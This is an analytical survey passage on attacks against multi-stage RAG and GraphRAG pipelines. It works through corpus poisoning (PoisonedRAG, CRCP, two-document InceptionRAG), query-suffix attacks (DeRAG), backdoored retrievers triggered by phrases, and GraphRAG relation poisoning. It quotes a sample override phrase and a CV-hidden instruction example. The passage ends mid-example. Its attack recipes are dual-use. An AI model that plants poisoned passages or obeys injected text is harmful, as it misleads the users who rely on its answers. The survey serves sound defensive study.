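# Adversarial robustness of multi-stage retrieval pipelines built on language models, and of their internal prompts

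## How a multi-stage retrieval pipeline works and who can write to it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for answering questions with a language model and a collection of documents, called a corpus. A search component finds text in the corpus relevant to the question, software adds that text to the model's input alongside the question, and the model writes an answer using both. Organisations use RAG because a language model's training data does not include their private files or events after the data ends. The corpus is also usually far too large for the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once, so the system has to select which parts to include.

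Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system, simple by current standards, split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each, picked the handful that best matched a question, and joined question and passage end to end as input for a small language model. They also showed that replacing the stored passages updated the system's knowledge without retraining. This is also a weakness, because anyone who can change the stored text may be able to change the answers.

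Current systems tend to have more steps, and a language model often performs several of them. A pipeline is a sequence of steps, called stages, in which the output of each stage is the input of the next. Sometimes the developer fixes the sequence in code, and sometimes a model decides the next step as it goes.

### One question on its way through

Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant about hotel limits for a work trip to Lyon, gets an answer, and then types, "And how long do I have to hand in the receipts?" The travel policy page on the company wiki gives the correct answer, 60 days.

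Long before she typed anything, software cut every wiki page into chunks, passages short enough to search and paste individually. An embedding model then turned each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map where texts with similar meanings are close together. The chunks and their embeddings are stored in an index.

Her question is a poor search query because it leaves out travel and only makes sense after the earlier exchange. So the first live stage is query rewriting, where a language model turns the question into something like "deadline for submitting receipts after a business trip".

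The retriever then computes an embedding for the rewritten question and compares it with the embedding of every chunk, usually by dot product or cosine similarity. It passes the best-scoring chunks to the next stage. Other retrievers match words rather than meanings, and some pipelines use both methods. Comparing embeddings takes little compute because the chunk embeddings already exist, but it is coarse, so a page about hotel receipts for customers might score nearly as well as the travel policy.

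A reranker corrects for that by comparing each chunk in the short list with the question in finer detail and reordering the list. It needs more computation per chunk, so it handles only a few. In many recent pipelines the reranker is itself a language model instructed to sort the list. The top few chunks then go to the generator, the language model that writes the reply.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, put this into a notation that is worth having. The retriever scores all N items in the collection. The reranker reorders the top n. The generator answers from the top k, where k ≤ n ≤ N:

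```
all N chunks → retriever → top n → reranker → top k → generator → answer
```

In their own experiments, on a product-search collection, n was 10 and k was 5. A document reranked sixth could not influence the answer, however persuasive its text. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that planted passages become the majority of the retrieved text once there are more than k/2 of them, which means at least three when k is 5.

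A planted document therefore has to get into the top n, then into the top k, and then change the answer. Yin and colleagues record whether it succeeds at each stage, and it can succeed at a later stage only if it succeeded at every earlier one. The main measure is usually the attack success rate, the share of attacked questions on which the attacker achieves their stated goal. An attacker who targets 200 questions and gets the wanted answer on 50 has a success rate of 25%.

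### The graph variant

Some questions, such as "What are the main themes in these documents?", have no single best chunk to retrieve. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) designed GraphRAG for such questions in *From Local to Global*. A GraphRAG pipeline has a language model turn the whole collection into a graph, then retrieves from the graph instead of directly from the chunks.

The steps run as follows. A model goes through each chunk and lists the entities in it (people, companies, places) and the relations between them, with a short description of each. Software merges these small graphs into a large one. An algorithm then splits the large graph into communities, groups of closely connected entities, and a model writes a summary of each community. When a question arrives, the summaries take the place of the chunks. In compact form, following Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words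 Can Distort Graphs*:

```
chunk c_i               → small graph G_i
all G_i together        → merged graph
merged graph            → communities C_1 ... C_k
each community C_j      → summary S_j
question + relevant S_j → answer
```

(Here k is the number of communities.) In the last step of the original design by Edge and colleagues, the model writes partial answers from batches of summaries and gives each answer a helpfulness score from 0 to 100. A final call then combines the useful answers.

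The graph contains sentences that no document author wrote. Edge and colleagues illustrate extraction with a short news item about NeoChip, an invented chipmaker that a firm called Quantum Systems acquired in 2016 and that has just listed on an exchange. The model extracts the relation that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded. That is a sensible reading, but the model inferred the end date of the ownership, which the news item never gives, and the graph stores it as a fact.

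Those inferences also persist. According to *Indexing Dataflow*, Microsoft's documentation for its GraphRAG software, the pipeline merges entities that share a name and type, and a model condenses their descriptions into one. A single claim from a wiki page can therefore go through extraction, condensing, a community summary, a partial answer and a final answer before a user sees it.

### What the internal prompts look like

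Each stage that uses a language model needs an internal prompt, which is instruction text that the developer writes and the software sends to the model, normally out of the user's sight. The best-known kind is the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The three examples below are invented for the expenses assistant, and curly brackets mark where the software inserts outside text.

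The rewriter:

```
Rewrite the employee's last question so that it can stand alone.
Keep all names and dates. Return one line.

Earlier conversation: {conversation}
Last question: {question}
```

The entity extractor, if the company uses a graph:

```
List every policy, department and deadline in this passage.
Then list which of them are connected, and how.

Passage: {chunk}
```

The generator:

```
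You answer staff questions about company policy.
Use only the passages below, and name the page you relied on.
If the answer is not there, refer the employee to Finance.
```

Passages: {top_k_chunks}
Question: {rewritten_question}
```

The user fills the slots in the first template, and whoever wrote the wiki page fills the slot in the second. The third template includes text from both.

Real templates are longer but have the same structure. Microsoft's published default extraction prompt for GraphRAG consists of step-by-step instructions, several worked examples, and slots for the entity types and the input text. Microsoft also offers a tool that writes such prompts automatically. The tool gives a model a sample of the collection (1% of 10,000 chemistry papers in Microsoft's example), and the model writes instructions and worked examples to suit it. In Microsoft's demonstration on podcast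 transcripts, the finished prompt included passages from the transcripts as examples. This tailoring is meant to improve extraction and seems to do so, but it also means that text by a document author can move from the data slot into the instructions, where it is sent with every later extraction call.

Even without such a tool, the two are less separate than the templates suggest. Once the software has filled the slots, the model receives everything, including the label "Passage:", as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Nothing in the format forces the model to treat the text after that label only as material.

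Database software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which somebody types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries solved this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent because they only predict the next token. He grants that developers can make attacks harder by marking the data sections or training models to prioritise the developer's instructions, but he doubts that such measures will ever prevent attacks completely. His argument is based on how the models work, not on measurements of how often attacks succeed.

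Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey, separates direct injection, where the user types the text, from indirect injection, where it arrives inside a retrieved document, a web page or a log. David C gives an example of indirect injection in which a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve the application.

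Corpus poisoning means adding or editing documents so that a pipeline retrieves them and gives a false answer. The documents don't need to contain instructions to the model. If somebody changes 60 days to 10 on the travel policy page, the model does what the developer asked and still misinforms the employee. Adding a sentence that tells the model to disregard the other passages would be indirect injection. One document can contain both attacks, and both require a way to get text into the collection.

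### Who can write to each stage

How hard it is to add a document depends on the collection. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) notes that many pipelines retrieve from a fixed set of sources that the operator knows in advance and few people can edit. For example, a law firm that indexes only its own signed contracts faces little risk of an outsider planting a document.

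Many collections are more open than that. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the company that runs the pipeline controls the retriever, the generator and the system prompt, while the text comes from editors, indexers, third parties and internal contributors. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) lists automated import, open contribution and a compromised indexing process as ways to get text into the collection, and also considers an attacker who alters the query before it enters the pipeline. Wen and colleagues assume an attacker who can only change a few words in a trusted source such as Wikipedia.

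The search software may offer no protection here. FAISS, the library that Lewis and colleagues used for their index, does not track who owns a document or restrict who may add one, as *TriShieldRAG* notes, so the surrounding system has to do any such checks.

An attacker does not need direct access to the model either. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) describes a pipeline that helps engineers diagnose failures in computer clusters by retrieving runbooks, the written procedures for fixing known faults. The runbooks come from sources such as a wiki with many editors. A false entry in such a wiki could lead an engineer to run a destructive command.

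Four groups matter at each stage. The user types the question. A document author is anyone whose text enters the collection, including the owner of a crawled web page. An insider has access to the company's prompts, index or import scripts. The software supplier provides the models, the search library or the default prompts.

| Stage | Input, and who can write to it | Internal prompt, and who can write to it | Stored output, and who can write to it |
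|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | Question and earlier conversation: user | Rewriting instructions: insider, supplier | Usually only logs: user (through the question), insider |
| Chunking and embedding | Documents: document author, insider | Usually none | Chunks and embeddings: document author (through the documents), insider, supplier (through the embedding model) |
| Graph construction (GraphRAG only) | Chunks: document author, insider | Extraction and summary instructions: insider, supplier; document author too, if a tool drafts them from the collection | Entities, relations and community summaries: document author (through the chunks), insider |
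| Retrieval | Rewritten question and index: user, document author, insider | Usually none | Usually only logs: insider |
| Reranking | Question and top n chunks: user, document author | Sorting instructions, if the reranker is a language model: insider, supplier | Usually only logs: insider |
| Generation | Question and top k chunks or summaries: user, document author | System prompt and answer template: insider, supplier | Answer, sometimes kept as chat history or memory: user, document author (both through the input), insider |

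Document authors appear in the input column of every row except the first, although they have no account on the system and may not know it exists. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds, for the last row, that one bad entry can affect later sessions if the pipeline keeps a persistent memory.

Suppliers are fewer and usually have more to lose, but they can tamper with the models themselves. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which somebody trains a hidden behaviour into a retriever, so that a trigger phrase in the question makes it return the attacker's documents. Other attacks train the hidden behaviour into the generator. A company that downloads such a model would find nothing wrong in its own documents or prompts.

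### Two kinds of false answer

In the receipts example, suppose the retrieved policy page gives 60 days and the assistant answers 90. The generator is at fault, because the retrieved text does not support its answer. If somebody has instead changed the page to 10 days, and the assistant answers 10 and cites the page, the answer is also false, but the generator has reported its source correctly.

In the strict sense, only the 90-day answer is a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. Factuality is agreement with the world, and checking it requires an outside authority on what is true. Output can therefore be true but hallucinated, or false but not hallucinated. In one of the paper's examples, a document claims that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town, and a user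 asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but still a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines hallucination more broadly, also counting "factuality hallucinations", which contradict real-world knowledge, so both answers about the receipts qualify. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the strict definition, which depends on whether a response matches the evidence the model was supposed to use. The strict definition is more useful for pipelines because it helps identify which part needs fixing. A better generator might fix the 90-day answer but not the 10-day answer, and a generator that follows its passages more closely could even produce errors like the 10-day answer more consistently.

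When a pipeline runs several models in sequence, whether an error counts as a hallucination depends on which model's input it is checked against. If a graph extractor misreads 60 days as 16, it has hallucinated. A generator that later repeats 16 from a community summary has not, because the error was already in its input. The extractor's hallucination has become the generator's false input, with no attacker involved.

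The employee sees none of this, only a fluent sentence and perhaps a link. A link tends to reassure people whether or not it supports the answer. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) showed participants chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Trust rose when citations were present, even random ones, and was lower when participants checked them. *Search Arena* (2025) found a similar pattern in people's preferences between answers from search-equipped models. Citations that supported the claim raised preference (a coefficient of 0.29), irrelevant ones raised it almost as much (0.27), and contradicting ones had no significant effect.

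In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to choose the more trustworthy of two answers, one of which was objectively better. Explanations such as source attribution steered people towards the better answer, but clarity, actionability and what they already knew also strongly influenced their choices.

But source attribution only helps readers catch an answer that departs from its source. If the assistant answers 90 days and the linked page says 60, an employee who opens the link will notice the discrepancy. She won't notice one if the assistant answers 10 and the page also says 10, even if that figure is wrong.

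## Planted documents and altered questions

A planted document has to meet two conditions before it can change an answer: it must reach the generator, and the generator must then give the attacker's answer, even if other passages contradict it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, express the attacker's aim as a product of two probabilities, which in plain words is:

```
P(success) = P(planted text reaches the generator)
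           × P(generator gives the attacker's answer, if it does)
```

If an attacker's document reaches the generator on 90% of the target questions, and its text leads the generator to give the attacker's answer on 80% of those, the attack succeeds on 72% of the questions.

The two conditions can conflict. The text that best matches "What is the deadline for submitting travel receipts?" is a copy of that question, but a copy contains no false deadline. A convincing notice about a new 10-day rule contains a false deadline but may match the question less closely than the genuine policy page does.

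### PoisonedRAG

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) wrote each planted text in two segments, one to get the text retrieved and one to support the false answer. In their white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the retriever's parameters and, according to Tran and colleagues, generates the first segment with HotFlip, an older algorithm that swaps words to raise a score. In their black-box attack, the attacker can't look inside the retriever, so the planted text includes the target question word for word.

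The black-box attack in *PoisonedRAG* (2024) succeeded on 97% of target questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search questions with answers in Wikipedia. The attacker planted five texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 clean ones. Five earlier methods stayed below 70%. Zou and colleagues tried defences that included paraphrasing and a filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability, but these were not enough to stop the attack. The paper appeared at a security conference in August 2025, but the preprint dates from February 2024, so the 97% figure describes models that are now several generations old.

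The generator receives only the top k passages, and earlier studies usually set k at 5, according to Zhang and colleagues. Five planted texts among 2.7 million can therefore fill the generator's whole input and leave no correct passage to contradict them. When Zhang and colleagues reran the attack with only two planted texts and k at 10, it succeeded on 32.3% of questions from NQ, 51.3% from MS MARCO, which comes from web searches, and 76.2% from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. They also used a newer generator, Gemini-2.0-Flash, so the number of planted texts may not explain the whole difference from the earlier results.

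Other researchers have tried to plant fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks. Chang, Li and colleagues also plant a single document in *One Shot Dominance*, and they object that previous methods either needed several or worked only on simple questions.

### What chunking and reranking do to a planted document

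In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that most of this research used a pipeline that was unrealistically easy to attack. It indexed whole documents rather than chunks and passed the retriever's results to the generator without reranking them.

Suppose a planted page opens with the employee's question, continues with some background, and only then gives the false 10-day limit. After the page is split, the chunk with the question lacks the answer, and the chunk with the answer looks less like the question. The reranker, usually a cross-encoder that processes the question and one chunk together, further hinders the attacker because it favours chunks that make sense on their own and answer the question directly.

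To measure the damage from chunking, Nie and colleagues define the signal retention rate (SRR):

```
SRR = similarity of the best chunk to the question
      ÷ similarity of the whole document to the question
```

If the whole document has a similarity of 0.80 and its three chunks have 0.24, 0.56 and 0.31, the SRR is 0.56 ÷ 0.80 = 0.70. In their tests, rerankers reliably moved a chunk into the final selection once the SRR reached this value. Because the SRR is a ratio, a document that matches the question badly can still have a high one.

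They calculated it for 100 planted documents per method on NQ. With 128-character chunks, the median for PoisonedRAG was 0.319, and all of its documents fell below the 0.70 threshold. Their own method had a median of 0.807, with 7% of documents below the threshold. With 512-character chunks, their method's median was 0.947.

But 128 characters is only about 20 English words, a fifth of the passage length that Lewis and colleagues used in 2020. When chunks shrank from 512 to 128 characters, the older attacks' medians fell by about 0.39, which puts PoisonedRAG at roughly 0.71 at 512 characters, right at the threshold. Fragmentation therefore seems to matter most when chunks are very small. PoisonedRAG's 0.319 at 128 characters is surprising, because its black-box texts contain the whole question and most search questions fit into 128 characters. At least one chunk should match well unless a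 cut splits the question.

The attack success rates are easier to interpret. Nie and colleagues ran four attacks on two pipelines, one with only a retriever and a generator, and one that added chunking and reranking. The attacks were PoisonedRAG; their own method, CRCP; RAG Paradox, a black-box attack with natural-looking documents; and Joint-GCG, which optimises its text against the retriever and the generator together. The results below are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

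| Attack | NQ: simple → full pipeline | HotpotQA: simple → full | MS MARCO: simple → full |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 88.2% → 13.3% | 87.6% → 16.7% | 85.3% → 15.3% |
| RAG Paradox | 90.2% → 15.1% | 85.3% → 15.3% | 89.3% → 15.7% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% → 32.2% | 93.8% → 34.8% | 90.1% → 35.8% |
| CRCP | 92.8% → 92.2% | 92.6% → 91.8% | 90.1% → 89.2% |

PoisonedRAG also stayed between 12% and 17% in the full pipeline with the other five generators, which ranged from LLaMA-2-7B (2023) to Qwen3-Max (2025). The full pipeline also kept most of its accuracy under PoisonedRAG. On NQ with GPT-4o, it answered 45.1% of questions correctly without an attack, 40.3% under PoisonedRAG and 13.6% under CRCP.

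### An attack built for the full pipeline

CRCP survives the later stages because it optimises its documents for them. A language model drafts the document, and an algorithm then repeatedly swaps words to improve four things together: the retriever's score for individual chunks at several chunk sizes, the reranker's score for those chunks, how closely each chunk stays on the subject of the question, and how stable the score is when chunk boundaries move. The finished document consists of short passages that each make sense alone, so almost any way of splitting it leaves a usable chunk.

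When Nie and colleagues optimised only the retriever's score, the attack's success rate on NQ with GPT-4o fell from 92.2% to 14.2%, about the level of PoisonedRAG. It is less clear which of the other parts matters most. Removing only the reranker's score reduced success to 55.8%, and removing only the term for staying on the subject reduced it to 43.4%. Yet Nie and colleagues call the reranker term the most important and report a 19-point loss from removing the other, although their table implies a loss of nearly 49.

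CRCP was still somewhat less successful with smaller chunks, succeeding about 88% to 94% of the time with 512-character chunks and 80% to 86% with 128-character chunks. Success fell to between 70% and 77% when small chunks were combined with late chunking, which runs the whole document through the embedding model before splitting it. Each chunk's embedding then also reflects the surrounding text, which dilutes a passage that the attacker wrote to stand alone.

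The attacker in this study doesn't know the victim's chunk size and has no access to its models. In the main setting, the attacker must know or guess the architecture family of the victim's models, and uses open-source models from the same family as surrogates to calculate which word changes would raise the scores. The fallback setting needs no surrogates, but the attacker must see the reranker's scores, and an assistant like the one for expenses shows its users only an answer.

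Nie and colleagues propose that an attacker with no suitable surrogate reranker use a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO. They say this is sufficient because attacks transfer well between rerankers of the same class, but the table they cite reports only the results of removing parts of the method, which don't measure transfer. They did test two victim rerankers, MonoT5 and BGE-Reranker-Base, with similar success on both. Both are dedicated scoring models, so the results don't show whether a CRCP document would fool a general language model given sorting instructions. Yin and colleagues have independently run a comparable survival study on seven attacks.

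### A false claim split between two documents

All of these attacks put the complete false claim into a single document, even when they plant several, so a filter that checks passages one at a time could detect it. Zhang and colleagues split the claim between two documents and rely on the generator to combine the parts.

The attribute document gives the attacker's answer as a fact about a different subject. The bridge document links that subject to the real subject of the question without giving the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many episodes the fourth season of the television drama *Chicago Fire* has. The attribute document describes a similar series called *Seattle Fire*, whose fourth season has 26 episodes. According to the bridge document, both series have the same number of episodes in their fourth season. The model combines the two documents and answers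 26.

The same trick would work with the travel policy. One planted page could give a 10-day deadline for training budget claims, and another could mention that travel receipts follow the same deadline as training claims. Neither page gives a false deadline for travel receipts, and both would look ordinary on a company wiki.

The attack needs both planted documents in the top ten, and Zhang and colleagues found that both reached it for 95% to 100% of questions across three retrievers and three datasets. With Gemini-2.0-Flash and two planted documents among the ten passages, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of NQ questions, 90.3% of HotpotQA questions and 83.3% of MS MARCO questions. However, this pipeline passed the retriever's top ten directly to the generator, without the reranker that stopped most attacks in Nie and colleagues' tests.

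Zhang and colleagues also tested reworded questions. They built the documents from the original question, had a model write five paraphrases of it, and searched with the paraphrases. The search still returned both documents for 99.9% of the paraphrases on average. The test covered one retriever, Contriever, and measured only retrieval, not the success rate for final answers. The paraphrases were also quite mild. In the published example, all five keep the name of the series, the season and the fact that the question is about episodes.

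The high retrieval rates are less surprising given that each document opens with the target question and ends with a list of its keywords. This also weakens the claim that the documents seem unrelated to the question when examined separately, because a filter could look for passages that repeat the question.

The logic alone doesn't explain the high success rates either. Each document also carries a suffix, a short phrase that presents its content as authoritative or tells the model to treat the two subjects as the same, which is close to planting an instruction rather than a fact. Success on Gemini-2.0-Flash was 42% on NQ, 66% on HotpotQA and 40% on MS MARCO without suffixes, and 50%, 73% and 41% with suffixes chosen at random from the candidate pool. A single optimised pair of suffixes, used for all questions, did no better, at 50%, 65% and 22%. Most of the gain seems to come from the last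 step, in which the attacker tries up to 25 variants per question and stops when one works.

Stronger models may be easier to fool in this way, since a model has to connect the two documents to reach the false conclusion. Zhang and colleagues report 46% attack success on NQ against Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and 88% against Gemini-2.0-Flash. The explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways. A generator that answers from each document separately and takes a majority vote never combines the two documents, but it also does worse on legitimate questions that need several documents.

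### Attacks through the question

An attacker can also change the question without altering the collection. Wang and Yu (2025), in *DeRAG*, add a suffix of at most five tokens to a question so that the retriever returns an irrelevant passage of the attacker's choice. The suffix usually consists of obscure words unrelated to the question.

They find it by trial and error with differential evolution, an algorithm that keeps a pool of candidates, combines existing ones into new ones, and replaces a candidate whenever a new one does at least as well. The score to minimise, for a top-ten attack, is:

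```
loss = max(0, similarity of the 10th-best passage
              − similarity of the target passage)
```

Both similarities are measured against the question with the suffix attached. The loss reaches zero once the target passage is in the top ten. To calculate the loss, the attacker needs the retriever's similarity scores but not its parameters.

Wang and Yu tested this on four datasets, with 100 questions and 1,000 documents from each. The table shows how often the target passage reached the top ten. A dense retriever compares embeddings.

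| Dataset | Dense retriever, optimised suffix | Dense retriever, random suffix | Keyword retriever, optimised suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 57.3% | 11.5% | 89.0% |
| FiQA (finance questions) | 52.0% | 12.2% | 81.0% |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 51.5% | 15.2% | 96.0% |
| MS MARCO (web searches) | 100.0% | 76.0% | 99.0% |

The search clearly outperformed random words on three of the datasets. On MS MARCO, five random tokens already worked for 76% of questions, and Wang and Yu suspect that their sample of the collection was small and repetitive. Sample size is a problem for the other results too. To reach the top ten of 1,000 documents, a passage has to outrank 99% of them, but in the full NQ collection it would have to outrank more than 99.999%. Also, the dense retriever was BERT-base, a general language model from 2018 with no training for search.

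The attack makes answers worse but doesn't plant a particular false answer. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 32.2% to 23.6% on 500 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and from 78.2% to 66.6% on 500 NQ questions. Wang and Yu also report a drop of more than 80% for the SQuAD questions where the target passage reached first place. That figure compares a small group of questions with the average for all of them, and the group may have contained harder ones.

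Their claim that the suffixes are hard to detect has a similar weakness. They report an AUROC of 0.20 for one detector, which means an attacked question received a higher suspicion score than a clean one only 20% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so reversing the detector's scores would separate the two groups fairly well.

A user who adds odd words to her own question mostly harms herself. This attack makes more sense if somebody else can alter the question before it reaches the pipeline, as *PIDP-Attack* assumes, or if the user wants a wrong answer from a company's assistant in order to hold the company to it. In a pipeline with a query rewriter, the suffix would also have to still work after rewriting. DeRAG sends the question straight to the retriever, so it does not test this.

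### Ordinary questions, badly worded

Most badly worded questions come from people who type quickly, write in a second language or paste in too much background. They want a correct answer and have not searched thousands of variants for the most damaging one. Tests of ordinary wording therefore measure the effect of a typical change. DeRAG searches for something close to the worst case, so a pipeline that handles typos well can still fail against an optimised suffix.

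*RARE* (2025), a set of robustness tests, alters questions in four ways: changing single characters, changing words (including typos and synonyms), changing the grammar but keeping the meaning, and adding irrelevant information. The added information resembles a DeRAG suffix, but it is not chosen to make the system retrieve a particular passage.

The effect of altering a question depends partly on the retriever. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) tests retrievers and generators separately before testing the whole pipeline. Keyword retrievers handled typos better than dense retrievers did, but handled redundant information worse. A more formal tone had the least effect on both. One likely reason is that a typo removes only one matching word for a keyword retriever, while every superfluous word gives it another chance to match the wrong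 document. A pipeline that uses both methods may be less sensitive to either problem, though it also gives an attacker two retrievers to target.

Retrieval can also make answers less stable. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) compares a model's answers to reworded questions with its answers to the originals. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, the similarity between the two on NQ questions reworded by people was 0.594 without retrieval and 0.370 with ordinary retrieval. The drop was much smaller on SQuAD (from 0.585 to 0.556) and TriviaQA (from 0.684 to 0.646).

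Retrieval could plausibly have this effect, because a small change in wording can change which passages the generator receives. The paper also tests adaptive pipelines, which decide for each question whether to retrieve. On NQ, one type that bases this decision on the model's token probabilities was even less stable, at 0.330. Similarity doesn't measure correctness, so some of the changed answers may have been better than the originals.

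This instability could also protect against planted documents, if a document tuned to one wording of a question drops out of the top ten when a user rewords it. The paraphrase test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that mild rewording offers little protection.

### What the attacker has to know

The success rates all depend on what each study lets the attacker know.

| Attack | The question | The models and the pipeline |
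|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Exact wording, which the planted text repeats | No access to the retriever's parameters |
| CRCP | Target question and reworded variants | Open models of the same family, or the reranker's scores |
| InceptionRAG | Exact wording, which both documents repeat | No access to parameters, but about 42 calls to the victim's model per question |
| DeRAG | Exact wording, and the ability to add to it | Similarity scores for the passages, over hundreds or thousands of search steps |

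Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker normally plants a document before the user has asked anything, and so can't rely on the question's exact wording. They therefore add the question's keywords to the documents, but the documents still open with the question itself. Their figure of 42 calls per question also assumes 100 target questions, because 40 of the 42 are each question's share of 4,000 preparatory calls. An attacker with a single target question would have to make all 4,000.

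How much an attacker must guess depends on the subject. Anyone who has worked in an office can predict that employees will ask about the deadline for receipts, but an engineer's question about an unusual fault is much harder to predict. In a pipeline with a rewriter, an outsider would know neither the employee's follow-up about the receipts nor the rewritten version the retriever uses. The high retrieval rates for paraphrases suggest that a near match is often good enough, but those paraphrases were complete questions, not follow-ups that depend on an earlier conversation.

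Some attacks don't require the attacker to know the specific question in advance. Tran and colleagues describe Phantom and AgentPoison, whose planted documents are retrieved only when a question contains a trigger phrase, and UniC-RAG, which optimises a small set of texts to work for many questions at once. UniC-RAG depends on the attacker's sample of questions resembling what users ask. All three require white-box access to the retriever, and the two trigger attacks also require white-box access to the generator, so the attacker needs to know far more about the models than when targeting a specific question. A company can make this harder by keeping its choice of models private. Using a commercial embedding model protects it less, because Tran and colleagues also describe an attack that needs only access to the embedding service, which suppliers generally sell to anyone.

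## Attacks on the construction of a knowledge graph

Indexing in a GraphRAG pipeline turns documents into entries in a graph, so a planted document rarely reaches the generator in the attacker's own words. A false claim must get through this extra step, but if it does, it can end up in a description or summary that the pipeline uses for many different questions.

### Graph indexing, step by step

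Suppose the company with the expenses assistant builds a graph from its wiki. A model goes through the travel policy page chunk by chunk and might extract something like this:

```
entities:   travel receipts, Finance, 60 days
relations:  travel receipts → 60 days   (deadline for submission)
            travel receipts → Finance   (department that receives them)
```

The extraction model may misread a figure. It also handles each chunk separately, so if a chunk begins "They must be submitted within 60 days" and the previous chunk explained what "they" are, the model has to guess or leave the relation out. An attacker has to write text from which the model can extract something. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a planted instruction such as "ignore all previous requirements" has no effect on GraphRAG because it contains no meaningful entities or relations to store. That argument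 concerns the contents of the finished graph and doesn't rule out an instruction that affects the extraction model while it works.

Merging entities by name and type can combine different entities or fail to combine duplicates. Two employees called J. Martin may become one person, while "Travel Office" and "the travel desk" may remain two entities, each with half of the relations. An attacker can also exploit this rule to attach a false description to a trusted entity just by using its exact name.

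Condensing an entity's descriptions into one can also distort them. If nine pages give a deadline of 60 days and one gives 10, the model might keep the majority figure, mention both, or write that the deadline has changed. The condensed description may not show which page each claim came from.

The design by Edge and colleagues next detects communities with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups of entities with more relations among themselves than chance would produce. The algorithm uses only the pattern of relations, not whether they are true, so a few false relations can move an entity into a different community. An entity with no relations to the rest of the graph ends up in a tiny community that searches seldom reach.

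A false claim in a community summary can affect the answer to every question that draws on that community, including questions the attacker did not anticipate. Summaries also leave things out. When a community is too large for the model's input, the original design adds relations in order of combined degree, highest first, until the space runs out. A relation's combined degree is the sum of the degrees of the two entities it connects, and an entity's degree is the number of relations attached to it.

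Microsoft's software also uses degree to rank relations when a question arrives. Degree is a sensible rough measure of importance, since an entity that appears in many relations is probably central to the collection, but anyone who can add relations can raise an entity's degree.

GraphRAG systems usually offer two ways to search the finished graph, and the success of an attack depends heavily on which one is used. Global search answers from the community summaries and suits questions about a whole collection. Local search starts from the entities that best match the question and gathers their relations and neighbours, which suits questions such as the one about receipts.

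### Why PoisonedRAG works less well on a graph

In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants a copy of the question together with a false answer. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several connected facts, the attack succeeded on 88.4% of the questions with plain retrieval and on 57.6% with GraphRAG.

They attribute the drop to how GraphRAG indexes and retrieves text. During indexing, it merges the entities and relations from the planted text with information from other documents about the same entities, so the attacker's carefully worded passage may remain only as one claim among several in a condensed description. During retrieval, it looks up entities and their neighbours instead of whole passages. The copied question therefore helps much less than it did before in getting the passage retrieved, and correct relations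 from the same part of the graph may reach the generator along with the false one.

Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation with more detail about the text's structure. A copied question asks about a relation without stating one, so the model has little to extract from it. The false answer that follows typically has few connections to the existing graph, so it forms a small, separate community that ranks low in retrieval.

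Their own measurements roughly match the earlier ones. On MuSiQue, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 84.2% of questions with plain retrieval and on 53.6% with local search on a graph. A graph therefore offers only partial protection, even against an attack not designed for graphs.

### One false relation for many questions

Liang and colleagues also designed GRAGPoison, an attack for graphs. Questions about the same subject often depend on the same fact, so GRAGPoison targets that shared fact, whereas PoisonedRAG needs separate planted texts for every question.

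They illustrate it with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. In a simplified version of the example, the graph records that Stuxnet uses technique A, and links technique A to countermeasures and warning signs. One user asks how to defend against the technique Stuxnet uses, and another asks how to detect it. Both answers depend on the relation between Stuxnet and technique A, so if an attacker makes the pipeline follow a relation to technique B instead, both will be wrong.

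The attacker begins by working out which relations each target question depends on, and then looks for a small set of relations that covers all of the questions. Computer scientists call this the set cover problem. Finding the smallest possible set is hard in general, so the attack uses a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the relation that covers the most questions not yet covered. Here is an invented example with eight questions:

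```
relation 1 covers questions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
relation 2 covers questions 4, 5, 6, 7
relation 3 covers questions 6, 7, 8

pick relation 1  → 1 to 5 covered
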